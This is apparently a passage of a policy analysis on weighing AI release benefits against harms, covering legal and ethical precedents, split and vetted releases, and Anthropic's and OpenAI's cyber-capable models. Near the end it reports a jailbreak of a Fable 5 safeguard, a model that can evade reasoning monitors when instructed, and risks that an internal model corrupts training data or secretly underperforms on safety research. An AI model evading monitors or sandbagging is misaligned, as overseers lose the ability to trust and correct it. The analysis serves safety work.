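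Other cases state the exception more strictly. *Casino Airlines v. National Transportation Safety Board* quotes earlier decisions requiring that the agency "would clearly have acted on that ground even if the other were ...". If nobody knows what the agency would have done, the decision stands under the wording in BDPCS but not under the stricter wording. The stricter wording is more suitable for AI releases because it gives developers a reason to record in advance which grounds they would have acted on without the others.

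The rule also requires the grounds to be independent. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission*, decided in 1989, the Commission had stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air contrasting views on public issues, after concluding that it was unconstitutional and did not serve the public interest. The court upheld the decision on the public interest ground alone, while admitting that the Commission had "somewhat entangled" the two. A judge writing separately accused the majority of "blue penciling" the constitutional ground out of the decision. The Commission had written that the doctrine violated the First Amendment "and thereby disserves the public interest". Read literally, "thereby" makes the public interest ground depend on the constitutional one, so it would fail if the constitutional ground did.

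#### What the rule implies for a release

In these cases, a single valid ground was enough to uphold the decision, just as a single sufficient benefit is enough to justify a release. If the cyber benefit is 80, release is still better than no release without the biology benefit, the general benefit or both. In a cumulative case, no single benefit is enough. If the claimed cyber benefit of 60 proves false, the other two benefits can't justify full release, even though they are real, because they total only 55.

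If the biology benefit is the false one, the net benefit of full release falls from 45 to 15. The release still passes the removal test, but the developer might not have gone ahead with it. If its policy was to release a model only when the net benefit was at least 20, to allow for mistakes, it should have held the model back. The question behind the exception in BDPCS is whether the developer would have made the same decision without the false benefit. This is hard to answer honestly afterwards, when nearly everyone will say yes. A developer can avoid the problem by writing down beforehand which combinations of benefits it would consider enough.

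A false benefit can also change the comparison between options. Without any biology benefit, release to vetted users has a net benefit of 50 − 10 = 40 and full release has 15, so the gap between them grows from 5 to 25. Anyone who had chosen full release because the two were nearly equal would need to reconsider.

When the remaining ground turns out to be bad as well, an American court may send the decision back instead of making a new one itself. Roberts describes an earlier case, *Graceba*, in which the Commission had rejected a constitutional objection as late and had also briefly dismissed it on the merits. The court found that the objection wasn't late and told the Commission to consider it more fully. Similarly, reviewers of an AI release can show that a benefit is false, but the people responsible for the release should have to decide again with the corrected figures.

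A drawback of the legal rule is that an agency faces no penalty for a bad ground if another ground is good. Agencies therefore have an incentive to add spare grounds, and so do AI developers. A false claim should have consequences for the developer even when the decision stands. At the least, the developer should correct the published record, and reviewers should recheck every estimate that came from the same team or the same data.

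### Long lists of benefits

Some readers will distrust a release document because it lists so many benefits. Suppose a manager has wanted full release from the start for commercial reasons, and then reports that it is also the best option for cyber defence and for medical research, and the least likely to cause harm. People who compare charities call it *suspicious convergence* when an option someone already favoured turns out to be the best by every other standard as well.

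Simple arithmetic supports the suspicion. Suppose there are ten possible forms of release and several unrelated measures. The form that is best on the first measure has a 1 in 10 chance of being best on the second, and a 1 in 100 chance of being best on both the second and third. Real measures are usually related, which raises these chances, but being good on two measures is still much more common than being best on both. A hospital with the country's best surgeons probably has good nurses too, but it is unlikely to have the best nurses in the country.

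The benefits listed for a model can all be real, because useful technologies often have many uses. The electric motor drives pumps, lifts and sewing machines. A model that is good at reading and writing will help with bookkeeping, research papers and software, because all three draw on those skills. In the invented example, full release is the best option for all three benefits because more people can use the model. This isn't suspicious, because the harms of wider access are counted in the harm column, where full release is the worst option.

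The number of benefits a developer claims is a poor sign of rationalisation. A better sign is the absence of any trade-off, as when a developer claims that its preferred release is both the most useful and the safest. Another is that the developer reaches the same conclusion however the evidence changes. If testing cuts the cyber benefit from 60 to 10 and the developer then reports 50 units of educational benefit that it had never mentioned, reviewers should ask for evidence from someone else. They shouldn't assume that the new benefit is false, because a developer with a motive to look for benefits may find real ones.

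A long list of benefits also reduces the effect of random errors, but not of consistent optimism, which is the more likely fault in a company that wants to sell its product. Suppose a developer lists twenty separate benefits of 4 units each, for a total of 80 against harms of 70. If each estimate is typically wrong by 2 units in either direction, and the errors are independent, many of them cancel out. The total is typically wrong by about 2 × √20, or 9 units, whereas a single benefit of 80 with the same proportional error would be wrong by 40. But if the developer has exaggerated every benefit by 15%, the errors don't cancel. The true total is then just under 70, and the release does slightly more harm than good.

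A reviewer with a long list of benefits can rank them by the quality of their evidence and add them up from the top until they exceed the harms. If cyber defence and general work have the best evidence in the invented example, the reviewer reaches 85 and can stop, because full release is already better than no release. The biology benefit still matters for the choice between full and vetted release. Open access to the biology ability is only 2 units better than vetted access, so if the biology benefit is even modestly exaggerated, open access would be a mistake.

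## Splitting a release into parts

Opening the biology ability to everyone is slightly better than limiting it to vetted users, but opening the cyber ability to everyone is much worse. Full release and release to vetted users each give the public the same access to every ability. A developer that can set access separately for each ability, as some already do for cyber work, can do better than either.

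### Increments

An *increment* is the extra benefit and extra harm of moving from one option to the next wider one. Going from vetted to full release raises the total benefit from 60 to 115 and the total harm from 10 to 70. The step therefore adds 55 units of benefit and 60 of harm, a loss of 5, even though full release is still 45 units better than no release. A wider option *b* is better than a narrower option *a* only if:

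B(b) − B(a) > H(b) − H(a)

Here B and H are the total benefit and total harm of each option. Most of the harm in this step comes from one ability:

| Ability | Extra benefit | Extra harm | Change in net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber | 10 | 42 | −32 |
| Biology | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| General work | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Total | 55 | 60 | −5 |

The developer should keep the cyber ability for vetted users and open the other two to everyone. This mixed release brings 50 + 30 + 25 = 105 units of benefit and 8 + 20 + 0 = 28 of harm, a net benefit of 77. That is 27 more than releasing all three abilities only to vetted users, so splitting the release is worthwhile if the staff and software it needs cost less than 27 units.

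A cautious developer might vet biology users as well, which would reduce the harm from 28 to 10 and the net benefit only from 77 to 75.

The case for splitting a release still holds when the benefit is sufficient. In the earlier variant with a cyber benefit of 80, vetted release was worth 70 and full release 65. Opening the cyber ability to all users still adds 42 units of harm and only 10 of benefit, because vetted users already provide most of the benefit. The mixed release would be worth 97, more than either alternative.

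A developer that widens access gradually should weigh the later steps as well as the next one. Suppose that letting small firms use an ability would bring 4 units of benefit and 6 of harm, and that adding large firms would bring another 15 of benefit and 5 of harm. The first step loses 2 units, but the two together gain 8. If the developer can't give large firms access without also giving it to small firms, rejecting the first step because of its loss would be a mistake.

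### Package deals in medical research

Research ethics committees, which must approve medical studies before they start, have argued for years about how to judge a study with several parts. Some procedures may help the patients in the study, while others only produce knowledge. If a committee compares the study's total benefits with its total risks, a helpful drug can make up for a dangerous procedure that does the patients no good. Research ethicists call this a *package deal*, and it is a fallacy when people could have the helpful part without the harmful one.

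Suppose a trial gives patients a new asthma drug and also takes a sample of lung tissue, a biopsy, purely for research. In invented units per patient:

| Part of the trial | Benefit to patient | Risk to patient | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New drug | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Biopsy | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Whole trial | 12 | 7 | 5 |

If patients could get the standard drug from their own doctors, also with a net benefit of 8 but without the biopsy, joining the trial would leave them 3 units worse off, even though the trial as a whole looks good for them. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* argues that the conventional way of assessing studies is not accurate enough to find all such risks, and recommends two methods that examine each procedure separately.

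Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed one of them, *component analysis*. Critics often accuse ethics committees of inconsistent decisions, as Weijer and Miller (2004), in *When Are Research Risks Reasonable in Relation to Anticipated Benefits?*, acknowledge. Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, describe how their method works. The committee first sorts the procedures into two groups:

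- A therapeutic procedure is one that doctors can reasonably believe may directly benefit the patient. Experts must honestly disagree about which treatment is best, a condition called *clinical equipoise*. The procedure must also be consistent with competent care, and its risk must be reasonable for the benefit it offers patients.
- A non-therapeutic procedure has to carry as little risk as sound science allows, and the knowledge it produces must justify that risk. If the participants are vulnerable, the risk can be at most slightly above minimal.

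The study passes only if every procedure does.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the *net risks test*, which does without the sorting. The committee first makes sure that the researchers have reduced the risks of every procedure. It then compares each procedure with the patient's alternatives, including no procedure. If an alternative would be better for the patient, the difference is the procedure's *net risk*. The committee must find that this risk is low enough and that the knowledge gained justifies it. Finally, it adds up the net risks, because many small risks can together be too great.

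The two methods give the same result for the asthma trial. The new drug passes component analysis if experts disagree about whether it is better than the standard one, and it carries no net risk because both drugs are worth 8. For the biopsy, both methods require the committee to judge whether the knowledge justifies 3 units of risk. If the researchers wanted five biopsies, the committee would have to consider all 15 units in the last step of the net risks test.

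Suppose the researchers use an old drug instead of the new one, because it works differently and could show what causes the disease. Experts agree that it is slightly worse than the standard drug because it causes more nausea, which makes its net benefit 7 instead of 8. Component analysis rejects the trial, however valuable the knowledge, because there is no clinical equipoise. Under the net risks test, the trial has a net risk of 1 and may be allowed.

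Wendler and Franklin Miller think component analysis is arbitrary. They compare two studies of patients with depression who go without medication for the same length of time. One uses brain scans to learn about the disease, and the other compares a new treatment with no treatment. Component analysis could allow the first and forbid the second, even if the risk to patients and the value of the knowledge were identical. They also doubt that anyone can reliably sort procedures into therapeutic and non-therapeutic. A research scan of a healthy volunteer seems non-therapeutic, but it has a small chance of finding a treatable brain tumour.

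*Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), a reply defending component analysis, argues that the test does not protect participants, allow research to proceed, explain how doctors may offer trials to their own patients, deal with studies that mix different kinds of procedure, or set consistent standards. The point about doctors is the most persuasive. A doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, and it is hard to see how offering a treatment that experts agree is worse could fulfil that duty. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* observes that doctors consider any net risk unacceptable in ordinary care, but research may allow one that is low enough.

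Bernabe and colleagues criticise both methods for combining several tasks. They want the risks and benefits to be listed first, then judged by how much each matters. The next step is to look for ways to reduce the risks, and only then to decide. They would leave most of the listing to the study's sponsor, who knows the details, and the decision to the committee. A safety case divides the work between developer and reviewer in a similar way.

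The net risks test suits AI releases better. It doesn't require anyone to label an ability as either helpful or risky, which would be misleading for a cyber ability that is both. For a full release, the test compares the access chosen for each ability with the best access available. Open cyber access has a net benefit of 10 and vetted access has 42, so the net risk is 32. The other two abilities have no net risk. The developer can't use the 25 units from general work to justify those 32, because it could offer general work without opening the cyber ability.

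An ethics committee may let a consenting adult bear some net risk in a medical trial for the sake of knowledge. That is a weak precedent for releasing an AI model, because most people whom an attacker might harm with the model never get the chance to refuse the risk.

### Sharing the cost of a dam

Engineers who build dams for several purposes must decide what each purpose adds. A dam can make a river deep enough for ships, hold back floods and generate electricity, and one large dam usually costs less than three small ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency created in 1933, built such dams across the south-eastern United States. The U.S. Code's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects* requires the TVA's board to work out how much of the cost of certain dams and power plants to charge to flood control, navigation and other purposes.

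The division of costs was controversial because the TVA sold electricity. If accountants charged less of a dam's cost to power, public electricity would look cheaper compared with private companies' electricity. Time magazine reported that the TVA's ousted chairman, Arthur Morgan, had accused another director, David Lilienthal, of wanting to charge most of the cost to navigation and flood control for this reason.

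Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, gives the estimated cost of serving each combination of purposes, from a 1942 study by Ransmeier:

| Purposes served | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---:|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Three separate projects would cost $554.4 million, so combining them saves $141.9 million. The *separable cost* of a purpose is the amount the builders would save by leaving it out. The dam would cost $412.6 million with navigation and $367.4 million without it, so the separable cost of navigation is $45.2 million. If navigation were worth less than that to the public, the builders should leave it out, even if the dam as a whole had a large net benefit. The same test applies to increments.

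The three separable costs add up to only $190.0 million. The other $222.6 million is a joint cost, which the builders can't avoid by dropping any one purpose. Water engineers usually divide it by the *separable costs-remaining benefits* method. They take the value of each purpose, or the cost of achieving it alone if that is lower, and subtract its separable cost. They then divide the joint cost in proportion to what is left. If each purpose is worth at least what it would cost alone, the sums are:

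| $ million | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost alone | 163.5 | 140.8 | 250.1 |
| Separable cost | 45.2 | 33.8 | 111.0 |
| Remaining benefit | 118.3 | 107.1 | 139.1 |
| Share of joint cost | 72.3 | 65.4 | 85.0 |
| Total charge | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |

Game theory, the mathematical study of how people with different interests behave, offers a way to judge whether such a division is fair. The *core* is the set of divisions that cover the whole cost without charging any purpose, or any group of purposes, more than it would cost to serve separately. If xᵢ is the charge to purpose *i* and c(S) is the cost of serving only the group S, a division is in the core when:

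Σ xᵢ = c(all purposes), and for every group S, the charges within S add up to at most c(S)

This also means that every group pays at least the extra cost of including it. For example, navigation and flood control together may pay no more than $301.6 million, so power must pay at least the remaining $111.0 million, its separable cost. *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Heaney and Straffin, 1981) applies this kind of analysis to the dams, and Young notes that Ransmeier had proposed much the same conditions before game theorists defined the core.

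The core can leave a lot of room for argument. It allows a charge to power of anything from $111.0 million to $250.1 million, so Morgan's worry was reasonable. The *Shapley value* picks a single answer. Imagine that the purposes join the project one at a time in random order, and each pays the extra cost it brings when it joins. The Shapley value is the average payment over all the possible orders. Navigation comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, and in the other two it joins just after flood control or just after power:

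(2 × 163.5 + 160.8 + 128.7 + 2 × 45.2) ÷ 6 = 117.8

The same calculation gives $100.8 million for flood control and $194.0 million for power, close to the engineers' results. If the joint cost were divided equally, the three shares would be $119.4 million, $108.0 million and $185.2 million. This fits the argument in *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) that even a large change in how accountants divide the common costs changes the final shares much less.

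With more participants, the methods can overcharge some of them. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied a shared water supply for 18 Swedish municipalities, which they combined into six groups. The engineers' method charged three of the groups a total of 29.80 million kronor, although those three could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million. The Shapley value charged them 27.69 million, also more than that. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, explain that the engineers' method considers each participant alone and everyone except one, but ignores the groups in between, which don't exist when there are only three purposes.

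Sometimes no fair division exists. In an example from Young, serving any one customer costs 6, any two cost 7, and all three cost 11. To be in the core, a division must charge each pair at most 7. Adding the charges for the three pairs counts each customer twice, so the total charge can be at most 21 ÷ 2 = 10.5, which doesn't cover the cost of 11. A joint project is still the cheapest way to serve all three, since serving two together and the third separately would cost 13.

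### From shared costs to shared harms

The test for separable costs also applies to harms, and groups of abilities must pass it as well as single ones. Suppose that offering the model gives thieves more chances to copy it, which adds 80 units of harm however many abilities the developer offers. In the mixed release, each ability still passes the test alone. Removing biology, for example, would lose 10 units of net benefit and wouldn't reduce the harm from theft. But the three abilities together bring only 77 units, so the release has a net benefit of −3 and the developer shouldn't go ahead.

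Dividing up the joint harm is less useful. Suppose the harm from theft is 36 units instead of 80, so the mixed release is worth 77 − 36 = 41. If the developer assigned 12 units to each ability, biology would appear to do 2 units of net harm. Yet dropping biology would cut the total from 41 to 31. The developer could avoid this mistake by dividing the 36 units in proportion to each ability's net benefit, much as the dam engineers do, which would reduce biology's share to 4.7. But every ability would then pass whenever the whole release does, so the division wouldn't help the developer decide.

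For harm to people, the group-by-group method in PRAISE is a better guide than cost allocation. Accountants have to divide a dam's cost because somebody must pay it, and one party can pay on behalf of another. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack still suffers the harm, even if the analysis assigns that harm to "general work". The argument for the core also assumes that participants can leave. A Swedish town that thinks its share is unfair can build its own waterworks, but a hospital can't opt out of the risk once attackers have the model.

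### When the parts can't be separated

Splitting a release makes sense only if the developer can provide one part without another. Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether someone plans to repair it or exploit it, so the developer can't release cyber defence and hold back cyber attack. It can, however, choose who gets the ability. It is therefore reasonable to weigh the 60 units of cyber benefit and the 50 units of cyber harm together, but a mistake to ignore the option of vetting users. Similarly, doctors can't use natalizumab to reduce relapses without risking a brain infection, but they can choose which patients receive it.

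A part with no benefit of its own may also be necessary for another part. In the asthma trial, doctors might need the biopsy to know when they must stop the drug to prevent lung damage. A committee could then fairly count the drug's benefit in the biopsy's favour. A later version of the net risks test, by Annette Rid and Wendler, includes a step for judging whether the benefits of other procedures justify a net risk. That step is reasonable when one procedure depends on another, but a committee that also used it in other cases would bring back the package deal.

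Some studies are hard to divide into parts. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* questions whether component analysis can work for trials that assign whole groups of people, rather than individuals, to different treatments. It may be unclear which parts of such a trial are therapeutic.

With an AI model, the separation usually depends on safeguards, and these can leak. In the mixed release, everyone can use the model, and only a block stops the public from using its cyber ability. Let L be the share of the extra cyber harm that gets through. Fully open access would add 42 units of harm, so if only attackers bother to get past the block:

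V(mixed release) = 77 − 42L

If a quarter of the harm gets through, the mixed release is worth 66.5 units. Its value falls below the 50 units of vetted release once L, the share of harm that gets through, passes about 64%. If the block fails completely, the mixed release is worth 35 units, less than the 45 units of full release, because attackers would have the whole cyber ability while honest members of the public would obey the block and get no benefit from that ability.

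A block can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. For example, a block on software attacks might stop ordinary requests to test or fix a program. If this cut the benefit of general work from 25 to 10, the mixed release would be worth 62. Neither this damage nor a modest leak would by itself make vetted release the better choice. But if a third of the extra cyber harm also got through, the mixed release would be worth 77 − 15 − 14 = 48, slightly less than vetted release.

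A stricter block would let less cyber help through but interfere more with ordinary work, so the developer should measure both effects on the version it plans to release. Skilled testers could try to get cyber help from that version while ordinary customers use it for their normal work. If the developer instead tested for leaks on a strict version and usefulness on a permissive one, the combined results would not be true of either version.

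When abilities affect one another, the developer also has to consider combinations of access levels. With three levels (none, vetted and open), three abilities have 27 possible combinations and ten have 59,049. Young and colleagues had a similar problem with the 18 Swedish municipalities, which could form 262,143 groups. They reduced the number to 63 by combining municipalities that already shared pipes or lay on the same natural pipe route.

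A developer could likewise group abilities that rely on the same skills, but it should avoid grouping abilities that need different access. If it grouped cyber with general work, its best option would be to vet users of both and open biology, which would be worth 52 units instead of 77.

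## AI models released to some users or with some abilities blocked

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model only to selected defenders. Two months later, it released a successor to everyone but blocked the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic had moved from vetted release to a form of mixed release, in the terms of the invented example. OpenAI had a similar arrangement by September.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

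Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company ruled out general release largely because this ability could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even with general release, though it was very uncertain about this.

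Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, which gives organisations the model so they can find and fix flaws in important software. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others. The terms limited them to cybersecurity, so nobody outside Anthropic could use the model for ordinary work. Vetted release in the invented example has the same drawback.

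Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to build similar models soon and feared that some would release them without safeguards. If that happens, repairs help most if made before attackers get such a model, so a slow programme loses much of its benefit.

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Comparing the model with Opus 4.6 is a sensible way to measure its benefit, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

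Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Far fewer flaws reached the end of the process than entered it:

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
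| Patched | 75 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in data showing that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's explanation is that it had reported many of the flaws only recently, that it probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to send reports more slowly. Security researchers normally keep unpatched flaws secret, so the secrecy isn't suspicious in itself, but it means outsiders have to take much of the claimed benefit on trust. Mozilla's results are some evidence against Schneier's view of Mythos.

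The shortage of people to make repairs resembles the defeater in the invented example, where defenders could not install repairs as fast as the model found flaws. Companies repairing their own code did better, using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For them, having staff to make the repairs may have mattered more than having the strongest model.

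In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had about 200 members, so it reached at most one in a thousand of those who would need the tools.

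### One model in two versions

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests on certain subjects. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and the user is told. The blocked subjects are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions adds a fourth, the development of other frontier models.

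Anthropic set access to the two most dangerous subjects separately:

| Users | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Weaker model | Weaker model |
| Glasswing partners | Full model | Weaker model |
| Selected biology researchers (planned at launch) | Weaker model | Full model |

In the invented example, a release that opens general work to everyone, limits cyber work to vetted users and blocks biology is worth 25 + 42 = 67 units. Admitting vetted biologists adds 8, for a total of 75. Full release is worth 45, so a restricted release could block a good deal of harmless work and still be worth more.

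Anthropic blocked a good deal in Fable 5, though it reported at launch that its classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But an average over all users is a poor measure of the loss to a biologist, whose every session might trigger a classifier. People who learn that they can't get help from Fable 5 may also stop asking, which would lower the figure without reducing the loss.

Anthropic has since admitted that it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. By August, Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients could then ask Fable 5 about test results, and students could use it to study biology. It still would not help with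 virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional researchers could not use it to develop drugs.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that its own protein design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The public cannot get that benefit from Fable 5, so a developer should count both the benefit and the risk of giving researchers access only for the version that researchers can use.

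In September, Anthropic relaxed the cyber block as well. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions, partly because the new version is allowed to look for software flaws, though still not to write code that exploits them. Opening this narrower ability to everyone is better for defenders than treating all security work as equally dangerous.

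### When a safeguard fails

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that no safeguard on Fable 5 is perfect. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, AISI made progress towards one in brief testing.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals after learning that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut down both versions for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

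Anthropic defended Fable 5 with an argument about marginal risk. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. All eight models Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, attackers gained almost nothing new from this particular failure. Anthropic ran these tests and wanted its product back on sale, but others can easily repeat them. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were very strong.

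Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Together, the shutdown and the extra flags caused far more harm to users than any harm Anthropic knew the failure itself had caused. The government could not have known that on the first day, when it had to choose between acting on an unconfirmed report and leaving a possible weakness open.

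Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a transparent legal process. It adds that withdrawing models over every narrow failure would halt new releases across the industry. A developer can reduce this problem by stating beforehand how serious a failure must be before it withdraws a model. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale that would score how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

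### OpenAI's strongest cyber models

In May, OpenAI also had three levels of access for security work, according to Claw Times. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had more precise safeguards, and some defenders of critical infrastructure had a more permissive version called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model on 3 September.

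OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the model. It believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely available. It supported the first reason with test results but offered no comparable estimate of the benefits.

The public can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but not to create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

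Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of possible harm that gets through could be higher than 8.5%, because an attacker can try again after a refusal, or lower, because other safeguards may catch what the model does not refuse.

One of those other safeguards may be weakening. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions. A safety case for a later model could not assume that fewer violations would continue to offset weaker monitoring.

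OpenAI's own tests of Astra's hacking ability show what an attacker might gain by getting past these safeguards. The company gave Astra 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and had it write attacks. The flaws had become public only recently, which made it less likely that Astra had seen them in training. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it took over a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In the V8 test, Astra had the access meant for Daybreak Blue users, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with it.

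### Models that anyone can download

All these restrictions depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because nobody else had its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses the model or recall it, and users can train away the model's refusals.

A developer therefore has to ask how dangerous the worst user could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, by training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The trained model was at most slightly better at biology than other downloadable models, and it was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and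 rated below "High", the level under "Critical". These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

This test was much better than checking whether the finished model refuses bad requests. But it measured only what OpenAI's own researchers managed with 2025 methods, and someone with better methods can still work on the same weights today. Astra already exceeds the level OpenAI used for reassurance, so the same argument could not justify publishing Astra's weights.

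Restricting access to an ability helps only while freely available models lack it. In a 2026 case, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company known for publishing the weights of its Kimi models.

Vetting users and blocking requests would not stop someone who had stolen a restricted model's weights from using its blocked abilities. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-funded state would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology ability without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe that any state was making this a priority.

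### The price of choosing who gets access

Selective access helps some defenders before others. People outside Glasswing benefit when a partner such as Microsoft repairs software they use. But those repairs don't protect a booking system that a hospital wrote itself, and attackers may turn to such systems once better-known software is safer.

An organisation's nationality also affects whether it gets access. Although Glasswing had expanded to more than 15 countries in June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations when it launched in September. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include others. Whether a foreign water company benefits from the model therefore depends partly on American policy.

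Selective access also gives developers power over an industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets the strongest model early may be able to offer services its competitors can't match. The developers also sell this access, so they have a financial reason to favour large customers even if others need help more.

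Anthropic suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body might eventually run such work. In the meantime, a developer could publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. It would still choose its partners, but both steps would make it easier to tell whether it was choosing them for safety or for profit. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This is fairer than lobbying if the same standards apply to everyone.

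Developers can also reach more defenders by sharing a model's results instead of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested patch or a security alert, so the user can't ask the model to write an attack. In August, Anthropic opened one such tool to business customers for scanning their own code, with a person approving each patch.

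This gives up some of the benefit, because security teams sometimes need to show that an attack works before anyone will pay for the repair. It also depends on customers scanning only code they are entitled to scan, since an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's software. But a small firm that would never have been admitted to Glasswing may be able to have its software checked.

### Models kept inside the company

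A developer can also keep a model entirely to itself. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use both models heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release.

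Keeping such a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it unless they steal it. But a model can also do harm without a malicious user, and inside an AI company it may have access to more sensitive systems than any customer would give it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview considers six ways the model could cause such harm, including corrupting the training data of later models and secretly doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, but admitted errors in its training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

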